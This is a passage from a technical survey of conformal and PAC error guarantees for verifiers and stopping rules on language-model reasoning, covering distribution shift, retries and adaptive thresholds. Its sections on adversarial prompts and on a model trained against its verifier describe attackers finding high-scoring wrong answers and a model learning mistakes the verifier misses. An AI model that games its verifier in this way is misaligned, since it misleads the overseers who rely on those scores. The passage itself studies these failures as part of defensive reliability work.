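The stronger rule had a separate threshold for each step, while the average rule had only one. Ringel and colleagues attribute the earlier stops to this extra flexibility, so the comparison does not isolate how the stronger guarantee affects when generation stops.

Even the stronger guarantee can miss a high error rate at one step, because it covers all stops up to that step together. For example, if 100 questions stop at the first step with 2 lost, and 20 more stop at the second step with 10 lost, the combined rate is 10%, although half of the answers given at the second step are lost. Ringel and colleagues note that a useful rule with a separate guarantee for each step would require unrealistic assumptions about the data.

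## What happens when deployment differs from the calibration data

A threshold's error guarantee holds only while new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration set. After release, users ask different questions, developers change the model or its settings, and some people try to fool the verifier. Which guarantees still hold depends on what has changed.

### Which error rates a shift affects

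The false alarm rate depends only on the scores of correct trajectories, and power depends only on the scores of wrong ones. The wrong-submission rate and selective error also depend on how common wrong trajectories are. The table shows the effect of changing one of these factors while the rejection threshold stays fixed.

| What changes | False alarm rate | Power | Wrong-submission rate | Selective error |
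|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trajectories that are correct | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Scores of wrong trajectories | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Scores of correct trajectories | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |

Statisticians call the first case label shift. In the earlier table of 1,000 generations, the success rate fell from 60% to 30%, which doubled selective error from about 30% to 60% but left the false alarm rate at 5%. A threshold set on correct trajectories therefore survives label shift, but a calibrated score does not. If the success rate changes from p to q, the true odds of success at each score become

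new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

A score of 0.7 that was accurate at a 60% success rate corresponds to a 40% chance of success when the rate is 30%.

The developer can estimate the new success rate without labels if nothing else has changed. The threshold in that example rejects 5% of correct trajectories and 40% of wrong ones. If it starts rejecting 29.5% of all trajectories, the share that are correct must be (40 − 29.5)/(40 − 5), or 30%. The developer can then reweight the old calibration cases to bound the wrong-submission rate again, counting each wrong case 1.75 times (0.7/0.4) and each correct case 0.5 times (0.3/0.6). *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) notes that this is simpler than correcting for a change in the inputs, because it requires only one weight per class.

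In the second case, the agent starts failing in a new way that the verifier does not detect. The false alarm rate stays at 5%, but power could fall to almost zero.

In the third case, the bound on false alarms fails. Correct trajectories may score lower because they concern an unfamiliar subject, or they may run longer, which gives their scores more chances to fall below the threshold. In the earlier example that mixed 5-step and 50-step trajectories, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.1% if users start asking only questions that take 50 steps.

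A new mix of prompts usually changes all three things at once. Suppose 90% of the correct calibration trajectories solve algebra problems and 10% solve geometry problems. The threshold rejects 3% of the algebra group and 23% of the geometry group, or 5% overall. If geometry makes up half of the correct trajectories in deployment, the false alarm rate rises to 13%, even though the model and verifier have not changed. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same.

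The outcomes can also change while the prompts stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the sampling temperature and the quantization (the numerical precision of the model's weights). These changes altered the score distribution enough that tests that used the same settings as calibration substantially overstated how reliable the thresholds would be in use. A developer who calibrates a model at full precision and then serves a compressed copy therefore loses the guarantee, even if users ask the same questions.

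### A bound based on total variation distance

A small shift between calibration and deployment can weaken the error guarantee only by a limited amount. Let P be the distribution of cases during calibration and Q the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same cases.

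For a fixed threshold c, let F_P(c) be the probability of an error during calibration and F_Q(c) the probability in deployment. Making an error at threshold c is one event, so its probability cannot differ by more than the distance:

F_Q(c) ≤ F_P(c) + TV(P, Q)

This holds for every c, including the one that the calibration data happen to select. With a conformal threshold, F_P(c) averages at most α over calibration sets, so

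average error rate in deployment ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

Chen and Li prove this bound for the wrong-submission rate of Tail-CRC. The same argument applies to false alarms if P and Q describe only correct trajectories. For a PAC threshold, F_P(c) is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, so the deployment error rate is at most α + TV(P, Q) with the same probability.

A developer who knew the distance could subtract it from the target error rate before calibrating. With a distance of 2 percentage points and a 5% target, calibrating at 3% would be enough. But if the distance is 5 points or more, this approach fails because the subtraction leaves no positive error rate to calibrate at.

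The distance is also very hard to bound from data. Comparing unlabelled scores from calibration and deployment can show that the distance is large, but not that it is small, because correct and wrong answers could have swapped scores without changing the overall distribution. Comparing the prompts doesn't help either. Two samples from the same source rarely share any prompts, and if a classifier can always tell which source a prompt came from, the distance between the prompt distributions is 1. With enough labelled cases from deployment, the developer could estimate the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of outcomes and scores, but could also use those cases to set a new threshold.

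The bound is often loose as well. Chen and Li's 4B model answered 47.9% of the DAPO math problems correctly at a limit of 4,000 tokens, but only 25.3% of the harder Omni-MATH problems. The distance is at least as large as the difference in the probability of any one event, such as answering correctly, so on these figures it is at least 22.6 points. For a 6.5% target, the bound is therefore at least 29%, whereas the cutoff chosen on DAPO gave a wrong-submission rate of 9.8% on Omni-MATH. Chen and Li also give a tighter version, which replaces the distance with the largest increase in the rate of wrong answers below any cutoff, but measuring that increase also requires labelled answers from the new source.

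### Thresholds moved to new problems

The 9.8% comes from an experiment in which Chen and Li applied cutoffs from DAPO unchanged to Omni-MATH. They then set new cutoffs using 300 labelled Omni-MATH problems. The table shows the 4B model's results on 300 other Omni-MATH problems. Selective error is calculated from the published rates.

| Token limit | Source of cutoff | Correct answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Selective error |
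|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,000 | DAPO | 25.3% | 9.8% | 28% |
| 4,000 | Omni-MATH | 17.8% | 3.7% | 17% |
| 8,000 | DAPO | 30.5% | 12.8% | 30% |
| 8,000 | Omni-MATH | 24.3% | 5.8% | 19% |

The cutoff calibrated on DAPO was infinite because the procedure did not have to withhold any of the model's answers there. It therefore could not filter any answers on Omni-MATH, where mistakes were about twice as common. Calibrating on easy problems can leave a system with no protection against errors on hard ones.

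The form of the answers also matters. The DAPO test answers are whole numbers, while 263 of the 300 Omni-MATH test answers take other forms. Chen and Li compared the boxed-answer score with the tail score for the 8B model, again using cutoffs from DAPO. At 4,000 tokens, the boxed-answer cutoff let through 42 correct answers that were not whole numbers, and the tail cutoff let through 90. The boxed-answer cutoff rejected correct symbolic expressions because it had been set using short whole numbers.

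Wang, Suresh and colleagues tested both of their stopping thresholds for reasoning models under two kinds of shift. When they calibrated on problems with short reasoning and tested on problems with long reasoning, the lower threshold, which stops generation on questions that seem unsolvable, did not reliably keep its error within the target. The confidence required to continue rises as the model generates more tokens, so this threshold can stop the model on a hard problem where it is making normal but slow progress. The shift had much less effect on the upper threshold, which stops generation early to submit an answer.

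They also calibrated on AIME math problems and tested on GPQA science questions, and the reverse. Thresholds tuned directly to the observed validation error went far over the target, while those with Hoeffding's correction stayed below it. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the correction is meant for sampling error and protects against shift only when it happens to be large enough. It adds 17 percentage points to the observed error with 50 validation questions, but only 3.9 with 1,000. A developer who collected more data from the wrong source would therefore have less protection against the shift.

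Wu and colleagues calibrated on s1K-1.1, a set of open-ended math and science questions, and tested on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500. Their method saved up to 60% of thinking tokens on held-out s1K-1.1 questions but at most 20% on the new benchmarks. On MATH-500 it did no better than a fixed token budget. The probe that predicts whether the answer has settled generally stayed within its error limits, but the probe that predicts correctness was overconfident. It was also overconfident on s1K-1.1, so the shift was not the only cause.

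### The same rule with different signals

Xie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on false alarms. They test rules that stop a model's reasoning when a question lacks necessary information. They calibrated the rules on GSM8K and measured how often each one wrongly stopped on answerable questions from four other benchmarks. Of these, only GSM-MC consists of GSM8K problems. Every rule below sets its threshold by conformal calibration on whole traces with a 5% target, and the rates are averages over 12 models.

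| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU (math) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of the reasoning | 4.5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 12.9% |
| Confidence in a trial answer | 5.1% | 2.1% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Entropy over possible answers | 4.8% | 1.3% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Density of uncertainty phrases | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

All four signals are close to 5% on the familiar problems. On new problems, the first three can be far off in either direction. Models' reasoning is shorter on UMWP and longer on MiP and MMLU, so the length rule stops too few traces on UMWP and too many on the other two.

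The phrase rule held up much better, and it also stopped more of the unanswerable questions on each benchmark. It probably held up because phrases such as "missing information" are rare in reasoning about answerable math questions, however long or hard they are. The conformal procedure does not guarantee this stability. Results also varied around the averages, and the rule wrongly stopped DeepSeek-14B on 9% of the answerable GSM-MC questions.

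A probe on the model's hidden activations did worst. With two 14-billion-parameter models, it had false alarm rates of 3% and 6% on GSM-MC, but about 31% and 40% on both MiP and MMLU. MiP has only 52 questions of each kind, but sampling noise does not explain errors this large. Xie and colleagues suspect that the probe relies on a mixture of features, some of which are only incidentally correlated with missing information in GSM8K. When they restricted the probe to a single direction in the activations, its false alarm rates on MiP fell to 8% and 19%.

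### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the developer can correct the threshold by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble deployment. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that this restores the conformal guarantee. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = probability of prompt x in deployment / probability of prompt x in calibration

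The same weights work when the calibration set contains only correct trajectories. The chance that the model answers a given prompt correctly is the same in calibration and deployment, so it cancels from the ratio. The ratio then differs from the original weights only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the threshold.

In the algebra and geometry example, suppose there are 300 correct calibration trajectories, 270 on algebra and 30 on geometry. In deployment, each subject makes up half of the correct trajectories. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for algebra and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for geometry, and the weights of all 300 trajectories add up to 300. The system rejects a new trajectory with weight w if

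(weight of calibration trajectories whose lowest score is no higher than its own) + w ≤ α × (300 + w)

With equal weights of 1, this is the usual rule of rejecting anything below the 15th-lowest score. For a geometry problem at α = 5%, the right-hand side is 15.25, so the calibration trajectories with equal or lower scores can weigh at most 10.25 in total. That allows two geometry trajectories, or one geometry and nine algebra trajectories. The weight depends only on the prompt, so the system can calculate the threshold before generation starts and use it at every step.

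Reweighting effectively shrinks the calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard approximation for the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 300²/833, or 108, so the true false alarm rate varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 108 ordinary trajectories. If a type of prompt is more than about 16 times as common in deployment as in calibration, its weight exceeds 5% of the total and the system can never reject it. The guarantee still holds, but power on those prompts is zero.

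Developers rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to tell deployment prompts from calibration prompts. This training requires no correctness labels. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the prompt's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial covariate shift, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighting the calibration data raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. But each measurement had only five input variables, and one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights assumed exactly the form of shift that the researchers had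 created.

Text is much harder to weight. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and estimates the weights from the embeddings. When the subjects changed on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, its prediction sets contained the right answer more reliably than standard conformal sets. The weights can still fail to reflect a change that the embedding does not capture, such as a small difference in wording that makes a problem much harder.

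The method also requires every kind of prompt in deployment to have some chance of appearing in calibration, because no weight can make up for a subject with no examples. The model, verifier and settings must also stay the same. Reweighting prompts would not correct the thresholds affected by quantization or temperature, because the prompts had not changed in those cases.

### PAC thresholds and selective error under shift

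Weighted conformal thresholds bound the error only on average over calibration sets. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) obtains a PAC guarantee by randomly discarding some of the calibration data. The method keeps each case with probability w/b, where w is the case's weight and b is the largest possible weight. The remaining cases are distributed like independent draws from deployment, so the usual binomial calculation applies.

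In the example, b is 5. The procedure keeps all 30 geometry trajectories and each algebra trajectory with probability 1/9, or about 60 trajectories. At α = δ = 5%, a PAC threshold needs at least 59, so a calibration set of 300 is only just large enough. In general, the procedure keeps about n/b of n trajectories, so a shift that makes some prompts 20 times as common would leave only about 15 of the 300.

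When the weights are estimates, Park, Lee and colleagues use a confidence interval for each weight and choose a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights within those intervals. They tested the method on nine shifts in image data, including changes in the mix of image types and artificially distorted images. It met its error bound on all nine, and none of the existing methods they compared it with did.

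Selective error needs a different approach, because it can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, construct an e-value E for each new answer, a nonnegative number whose product with the unknown loss L averages at most 1. Suppose the system submits an answer only if E is at least 1/α. For every submitted answer, αE is then at least 1, so

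average loss from submitted answers ≤ α × E[E × L] ≤ α

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, this bounds the wrong-submission rate. A second version of their framework controls the error among the answers the system chooses to trust, and both versions extend to distribution shift. They tested the framework on drug discovery, health predictions and language models.

### Recalibrating on new data

Recalibrating on labelled trajectories from deployment doesn't require knowing what changed. If those trajectories are exchangeable with future ones, the ordinary procedures apply again, with the same minimum sample sizes.

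Generating the trajectories can be cheap. Chen and Li estimate that generating 300 calibration answers at the 4,000-token limit costs $1.31 for the 4B model and $0.73 for the 8B model. But the problems they used came with reference answers, and labels for open-ended tasks may cost far more. The new data also describe only the period when the developer collected them, so the guarantee can stop holding again.

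### Monitoring for shift

A developer can decide when to recalibrate by continually testing whether new cases still look like the old ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on conformal test martingales, which apply the betting idea behind e-processes to a stream of cases instead of the steps of one trajectory.

For each new labelled case, the monitor calculates a conformal p-value, which is the share of cases so far that look at least as unusual as the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets against this. One possible bet, made when unusual cases seem to be becoming more common, multiplies the money by

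1 − (p-value − 0.5)

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the money reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise the alarm.

The standard version raises an alarm for any shift, even a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues therefore calculate weighted p-values, which allow for a moderate change in the inputs. A second martingale tracks only the inputs and determines when the system starts adapting the weights. It also helps find the cause of an alarm. If the main martingale raises an alarm but the inputs have not changed, the relationship between inputs and outcomes probably has. If the inputs have changed too, the new ones may be too far from the old data for reweighting to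 work. The weighted guarantee needs an extra assumption that earlier versions of the paper left out, though the researchers report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

To monitor false alarms, the developer would apply the test to the lowest scores of correct trajectories. The developer would have to let a sample of trajectories finish, including some the system would normally reject, and grade them. Monitoring all scores without labels would take less work, but it could raise an alarm just because the agent fails more often, which does not affect the false alarm rate.

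Detection can also be slow. Suppose the false alarm rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. Even the best bet for exactly this change multiplies the money by 2 for each rejected correct trajectory and by 0.947 for each accepted one. The money typically takes about 220 correct trajectories to grow 100-fold, and the system would reject about 22 of them.

### Prompts chosen by an adversary

An adversary chooses prompts based on how the system responds to them, so those prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts lead to a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly. These prompts add 1 percentage point to the wrong-submission rate for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds them and sends nothing else gets a wrong answer every time. The total variation distance between the attacker's prompts and the calibration prompts is at least 99 percentage points, so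 the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

Reweighting does not solve this problem either. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that ordinary covariate shift assumes a deployment distribution that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the calibration data. If the new inputs do depend on those data, the shift is called feedback covariate shift. Valid weights exist here too, but the developer must know how the inputs depend on the calibration data, which an attacker who probes the system and adapts to its threshold has no reason to reveal.

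Attacks can also come through channels other than the user's prompt. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that when several language models discuss a question, social pressure from the others shifts a model's scores. An attacker who controls some of the participants can therefore void a guarantee calibrated without such pressure. Weights based on the question cannot correct the error, because the question does not change.

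### A model trained against its verifier

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without an attacker. If a developer rewards a model for high verifier scores, training favours anything that raises the score, including wrong answers that look convincing. For example, a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers before training might let through 60% afterwards, because the model has learned to make mistakes that the verifier misses. This is not covariate shift, because the model now answers the same prompts differently.

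After training, the developer can freeze the model, generate new trajectories and recalibrate. The threshold is then valid for the new model, provided the calibration prompts were not used to train it. But if wrong answers now score as high as correct ones, a valid rejection threshold will reject few of them. Chen and Li avoid much of this problem by rewarding correct answers instead of high scores.

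### What robust conformal methods can promise

Robust conformal methods give guarantees that hold when an attacker makes small changes to an input. They assume that the input was exchangeable with the calibration data before the attacker changed it. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes the usual limit for images, a maximum total change in the pixel values. Within such limits, changes too small to see can drastically reduce the reliability of ordinary conformal prediction.

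The basic defence lowers the rejection threshold by a safety margin. Suppose the ordinary threshold is 0.30, and no permitted change can lower any trajectory's minimum score by more than 0.10. If the system rejects only below 0.20, any attacked trajectory it rejects would have scored below 0.30 without the attack. The false alarm rate under attack is therefore no higher than the ordinary rate, which is at most α. The margin reduces power, because the system now also accepts wrong trajectories that score between 0.20 and 0.30.

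The difficult part is proving how far the score can move. Many methods add random noise to the input, which limits how much a small change can affect the result on average. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows that a single noisy copy of the input can be enough, which greatly reduces the computation needed. The guarantee then depends on the noise being random, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed.

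These proofs are hard to apply to language-model trajectories. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in pixel values, since replacing one word can reverse a prompt's meaning and a complete paraphrase can preserve it. A changed prompt can also lead the model to write an entirely different trajectory, so limiting how the verifier responds to small edits would not be enough. The proofs also would not cover an attacker who writes a new prompt from scratch, because that prompt is not a small change to an ordinary one.

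A more practical option is to include attacks in the calibration set. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) found that the strength of the attack used during calibration predictably affects how often prediction sets contain the right answer under attack. With a suitable strength, that rate stayed close to its target over a range of attack strengths at test time. A developer could similarly calibrate on prompts written by people trying to fool the verifier, but the resulting threshold would be valid only for attacks like theirs.

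## Retrying after a rejection and adjusting thresholds in use

Many systems generate another answer after a rejection and submit the first one that passes. An error bound for a single generation does not carry over to this loop.

### Regenerating until an answer passes

Suppose an agent is right on 10% of its attempts, and a filter passes 95% of correct attempts (a false alarm rate of 5%) and 20% of wrong ones (a power of 80%). Out of 1,000 attempts, 95 correct ones and 180 wrong ones pass. With one attempt per prompt, the wrong-submission rate is therefore 18%.

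If the system retries until an answer passes, every prompt eventually gets an answer. Each passing answer has a 180/275 chance of being wrong, so the wrong-submission rate rises to 65%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. With up to N independent attempts, the share of prompts that receive a correct answer is

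(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Replacing a with s − a gives the wrong-submission rate. In the example, a = 0.095 and s = 0.275.

| Maximum attempts | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| 5 | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| 10 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 35% | 65% | 0% |

Selective error is 65% in every row, because retrying produces more answers without making them more reliable. By the union bound, the wrong-submission rate over N attempts is at most N times the rate for one attempt. A developer who wants at most 5% over ten attempts could therefore calibrate a single attempt at 0.5%, which would usually be very strict.

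### Why hard prompts make retries worse

The table assumes that all prompts are equally hard. If the agent always solves 10% of prompts and never solves the rest, one attempt still gives 18% wrong submissions. But with unlimited retries, the rate reaches 90%, because the system eventually submits a wrong answer to every prompt it cannot solve. Selective error also rises, from 65% to 90%. Of the answers that pass on the second attempt, 97% are wrong, because most of the solvable prompts already passed on the first. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern. When human experts regraded answers that had passed a verifier, they found more errors among answers to problems that had needed more attempts.

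Real models fall between these extremes. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Verifiers also repeat their mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judge models, so a majority vote over nine judge calls was no better than a single call. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls raised the share of correct submissions by up to 4.8 percentage points.

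*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already shown this limit for models that resample programs until one passes unit tests. Even with unlimited attempts, many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero.

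Changing the model also changes the filter's error rate. In Iyengar's comparison on HumanEval+, the basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, although GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs.

### Calibrating the retry loop

A threshold that works for one attempt may be a poor choice for several. Iyengar tested a patch verifier on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system could not try again after rejecting a correct patch. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold was worthwhile.

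Retrying can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, and 473 of those were wrong. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong, a net gain of eight correct answers. At these rates, retrying helps only if at least 86% of the flagged answers are wrong, and in this case 88% were.

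To calibrate the loop as a whole, the developer can generate all N attempts for every calibration prompt and grade the first attempt that passes at each candidate threshold, as with a halting rule. A stricter threshold can again increase the loss, by rejecting a right answer and then passing a wrong one. The developer should therefore choose the threshold with Learn then Test instead of ordinary conformal risk control.

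The problem gets worse over a long task when a system retries each step and builds on the first version that passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that retries make the system less likely to run out of attempts but do not change the error rate among accepted steps. If later steps cannot repair an error, a 100-step task needs an error rate below 0.05% per accepted step to succeed 95% of the time.

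### Conformal Language Modeling

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates a whole sampling loop, but the loop returns a set of answers instead of one. It samples answers one at a time and adds each one to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an earlier answer. The loop stops when the set's confidence score is high enough, or after 20 samples.

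Three thresholds control quality, similarity and stopping. The loss for a prompt is 1 if the final set contains no acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to find promising combinations of thresholds and test these on the rest with Learn then Test. They then choose the passing combination that best balances small sets against few wasted samples.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts get a set containing an acceptable answer. The guarantee doesn't identify which answer that is, and the rest of the set may be wrong. It suits a radiologist who can choose among draft reports, but not a system that must submit one answer automatically. Adding a sample to a set can only help it contain an acceptable answer, but when a system must submit one answer, each retry after a rejection gives a wrong answer another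 chance to pass.

The guarantee is also limited by what the model can produce. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that a set cannot contain the right answer more often than the samples do. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems above, sets drawn from ten samples would miss the right answer at least 39% of the time. If no thresholds meet the target, Quach and colleagues' procedure reports failure.

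The tests used chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA questions, with models that are now old. Averaged over 100 trials, the share of sets without an acceptable answer stayed at or below the target and was often close to it. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the model's token probabilities produced sets less than half as large as a rule that only counted samples. Reports and summaries counted as acceptable if they passed an automatic comparison with reference texts, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether a doctor or editor would accept them.

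A second calibration highlights individual sentences. Its guarantee is that, for at least a chosen fraction of prompts, every highlighted sentence is correct.

### Returning one answer with posterior sampling

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns one answer or abstains. For each prompt, the system samples 20 answers. A judging model rates every claim in an answer, and the product of these ratings is the answer's score. The system keeps the answers whose scores reach a threshold, adds abstaining as another option, and picks one of these options at random.

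In the experiments, abstention starts with a weight of 0.1 and the 20 answers share the other 0.9, or 0.045 each. If eight answers pass and two are wrong, the remaining weight is 0.46. The system then submits a wrong answer with probability 0.09/0.46, or 20%, and abstains with probability 22%. If only one answer passes, it abstains 69% of the time.

With very many samples, this is equivalent to retrying until an answer passes, with a 10% chance of giving up before each attempt. In the opening example, that change alone would lower the wrong-submission rate under unlimited retries from 65% to 47%.

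Calibration then makes the threshold strict enough to meet the target. The loss can still rise as the threshold becomes stricter, so the procedure replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This has little downside here, because each prompt's loss is already an average over the system's possible choices.

The guarantee bounds the rate of wrong submissions on average over calibration sets, with abstentions counted as harmless. It is exact when the system picks from a fixed number of samples, as in calibration. If the system instead retries until a sample passes, Emmenegger and colleagues prove the guarantee only in the limit of many samples per calibration prompt.

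They compared posterior sampling with an older method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer. Both methods met their targets on biographies and MATH problems. Deletion often left the mathematical solutions incomplete. As the target became stricter, the mathematical solutions that posterior sampling submitted became more complete, but the biographies it submitted became slightly more likely to contain a false claim. It can still meet its target because it abstains more often.

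### Choosing the tolerance after seeing the scores

The thresholds described so far require the developer to fix the error rate α before seeing the new answer's score. But a user who set α at 10% might notice that an answer would also have passed at 1% and then trust it at that level, which invalidates the guarantee.

Suppose a conformal p-value is based on wrong answers to 99 calibration prompts. The p-value for a new answer is the number of calibration answers that score at least as high, plus 1, divided by 100. If the new answer is also wrong, its p-value is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1. If answers with p-values at or below 0.10 are accepted, a wrong answer therefore has a 10% chance of being accepted.

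Suppose a user accepts every answer and reports its p-value as the tolerance. If all the answers are wrong, the error rate is 100 times the stated tolerance when the p-value is 0.01, 50 times when it is 0.02, and about 5.2 times on average. The average rises to 7.5 times with 999 calibration prompts, so more calibration data makes the problem worse.

Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, replace the p-value with an e-score, the reciprocal of an e-value. Let f be a number that is high when an answer looks correct, such as its estimated odds of being correct. Let fᵢ be the highest such number among the wrong answers to calibration prompt i, or zero if there are none. The new answer's e-score is

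e = (f + f₁ + … + fₙ) / [(n + 1) × f]

A low e-score means the answer looks correct. If the 99 calibration values average 0.5 and the new answer has odds of 9 (a 90% chance of being correct), its e-score is 0.065. With odds of 99, it is 0.015. If no calibration value is above 9, both answers have a p-value of 0.01, so the e-score is more conservative.

For a wrong answer, 1/e is its value of f divided by the average of all n + 1 values. By exchangeability, this ratio averages at most 1. If the user accepts an answer only when e is at most α, then 1/α is at most 1/e for every accepted answer, however the user chose α. This gives the guarantee

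E[(1 if the user accepts a wrong answer, otherwise 0) / α] ≤ 1

The post-hoc guarantee bounds the average ratio of error to the tolerance α, which is the usual bound on the wrong-submission rate when α is fixed. If the user changes α between prompts, the error rate at a particular α can exceed that α. For example, if a user chooses 1% on a tenth of prompts and there are no errors on the rest, the guarantee still allows errors on 10% of that tenth. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) introduced this average form because requiring the bound to hold separately at each chosen level was too strict for a useful theory.

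Dhillon and colleagues tested e-scores on mathematical solutions in which experts had marked the first wrong step. They scored every prefix of each finished solution and counted an error if the user accepted any prefix containing a mistake. The average ratio stayed at or below 1 with e-scores but exceeded 1 with p-values whenever the user accepted anything. The two scores separated correct from wrong prefixes equally well, but e-scores accepted fewer correct prefixes when tolerances were capped at 1.

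### Sending doubtful prompts to a thinking model

A system can also respond to a rejection by using a stronger model. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) first answers each prompt with a fast model that does not reason at length. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system submits that answer. Otherwise, it runs a slower thinking model and submits that model's answer.

The method chooses the threshold by fixed-sequence testing, starting with the candidate that uses the thinking model most. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss relative to the thinking model is then at most a tolerance ε.

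This guarantee bounds a loss measured against the thinking model's answers, not the rate of wrong answers. The guarantees for halting rules that compare an early answer with full reasoning have the same limitation. One version of the loss counts only the correct answers lost by not using the thinking model. If the thinking model is wrong on 20% of prompts and ε is 3%, the system can be wrong on up to 23%. Another version measures how much the two models' answers differ in meaning.

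*PAC Reasoning* tested this with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, with a tolerance of 3%, the system called the thinking model on 21% of prompts, saved 38% of the tokens and had an average loss of 2.1%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it saved 23% of the tokens with a loss of 6.2% against a tolerance of 8%. Choosing the threshold by observed loss alone led to losses of 3.5% and about 9.5%, which exceeded both tolerances.

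The confidence bound in these experiments is somewhat too optimistic. To save computation, the method draws prompts repeatedly from the calibration set, runs the thinking model on about half of the draws and doubles the losses it finds. *PAC Reasoning* acknowledges that the bound accounts for the randomness of these draws but not for the randomness of the calibration set itself. With these settings and a 0-or-1 loss that is rarely 1, the standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.4, so a threshold with a loss just above the tolerance would pass about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

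### Updating the threshold as prompts arrive

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) removes the calibration set. Its system, B-PAC, starts by sending every prompt to the thinking model, then uses the fast model more often as evidence accumulates that doing so is safe.

B-PAC can measure the fast model's loss only when it runs both models, so it keeps running the thinking model on a random share of the prompts that the threshold would leave to the fast model. If it checks a tenth of these prompts, it counts each loss it finds roughly ten times to account for the prompts it did not check.

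For each candidate threshold, B-PAC keeps a betting account whose balance grows if the threshold appears safe. With a tolerance of 8%, one possible bet multiplies the balance by 1.04 after a prompt with no loss. While the system still runs both models on every prompt, a loss multiplies the balance by about 0.6. If the threshold is unsafe, the balance does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 times its starting value. B-PAC adopts a threshold once the accounts for it and all more cautious thresholds have reached that level, which would take 59 prompts in a row without a loss under this bet.

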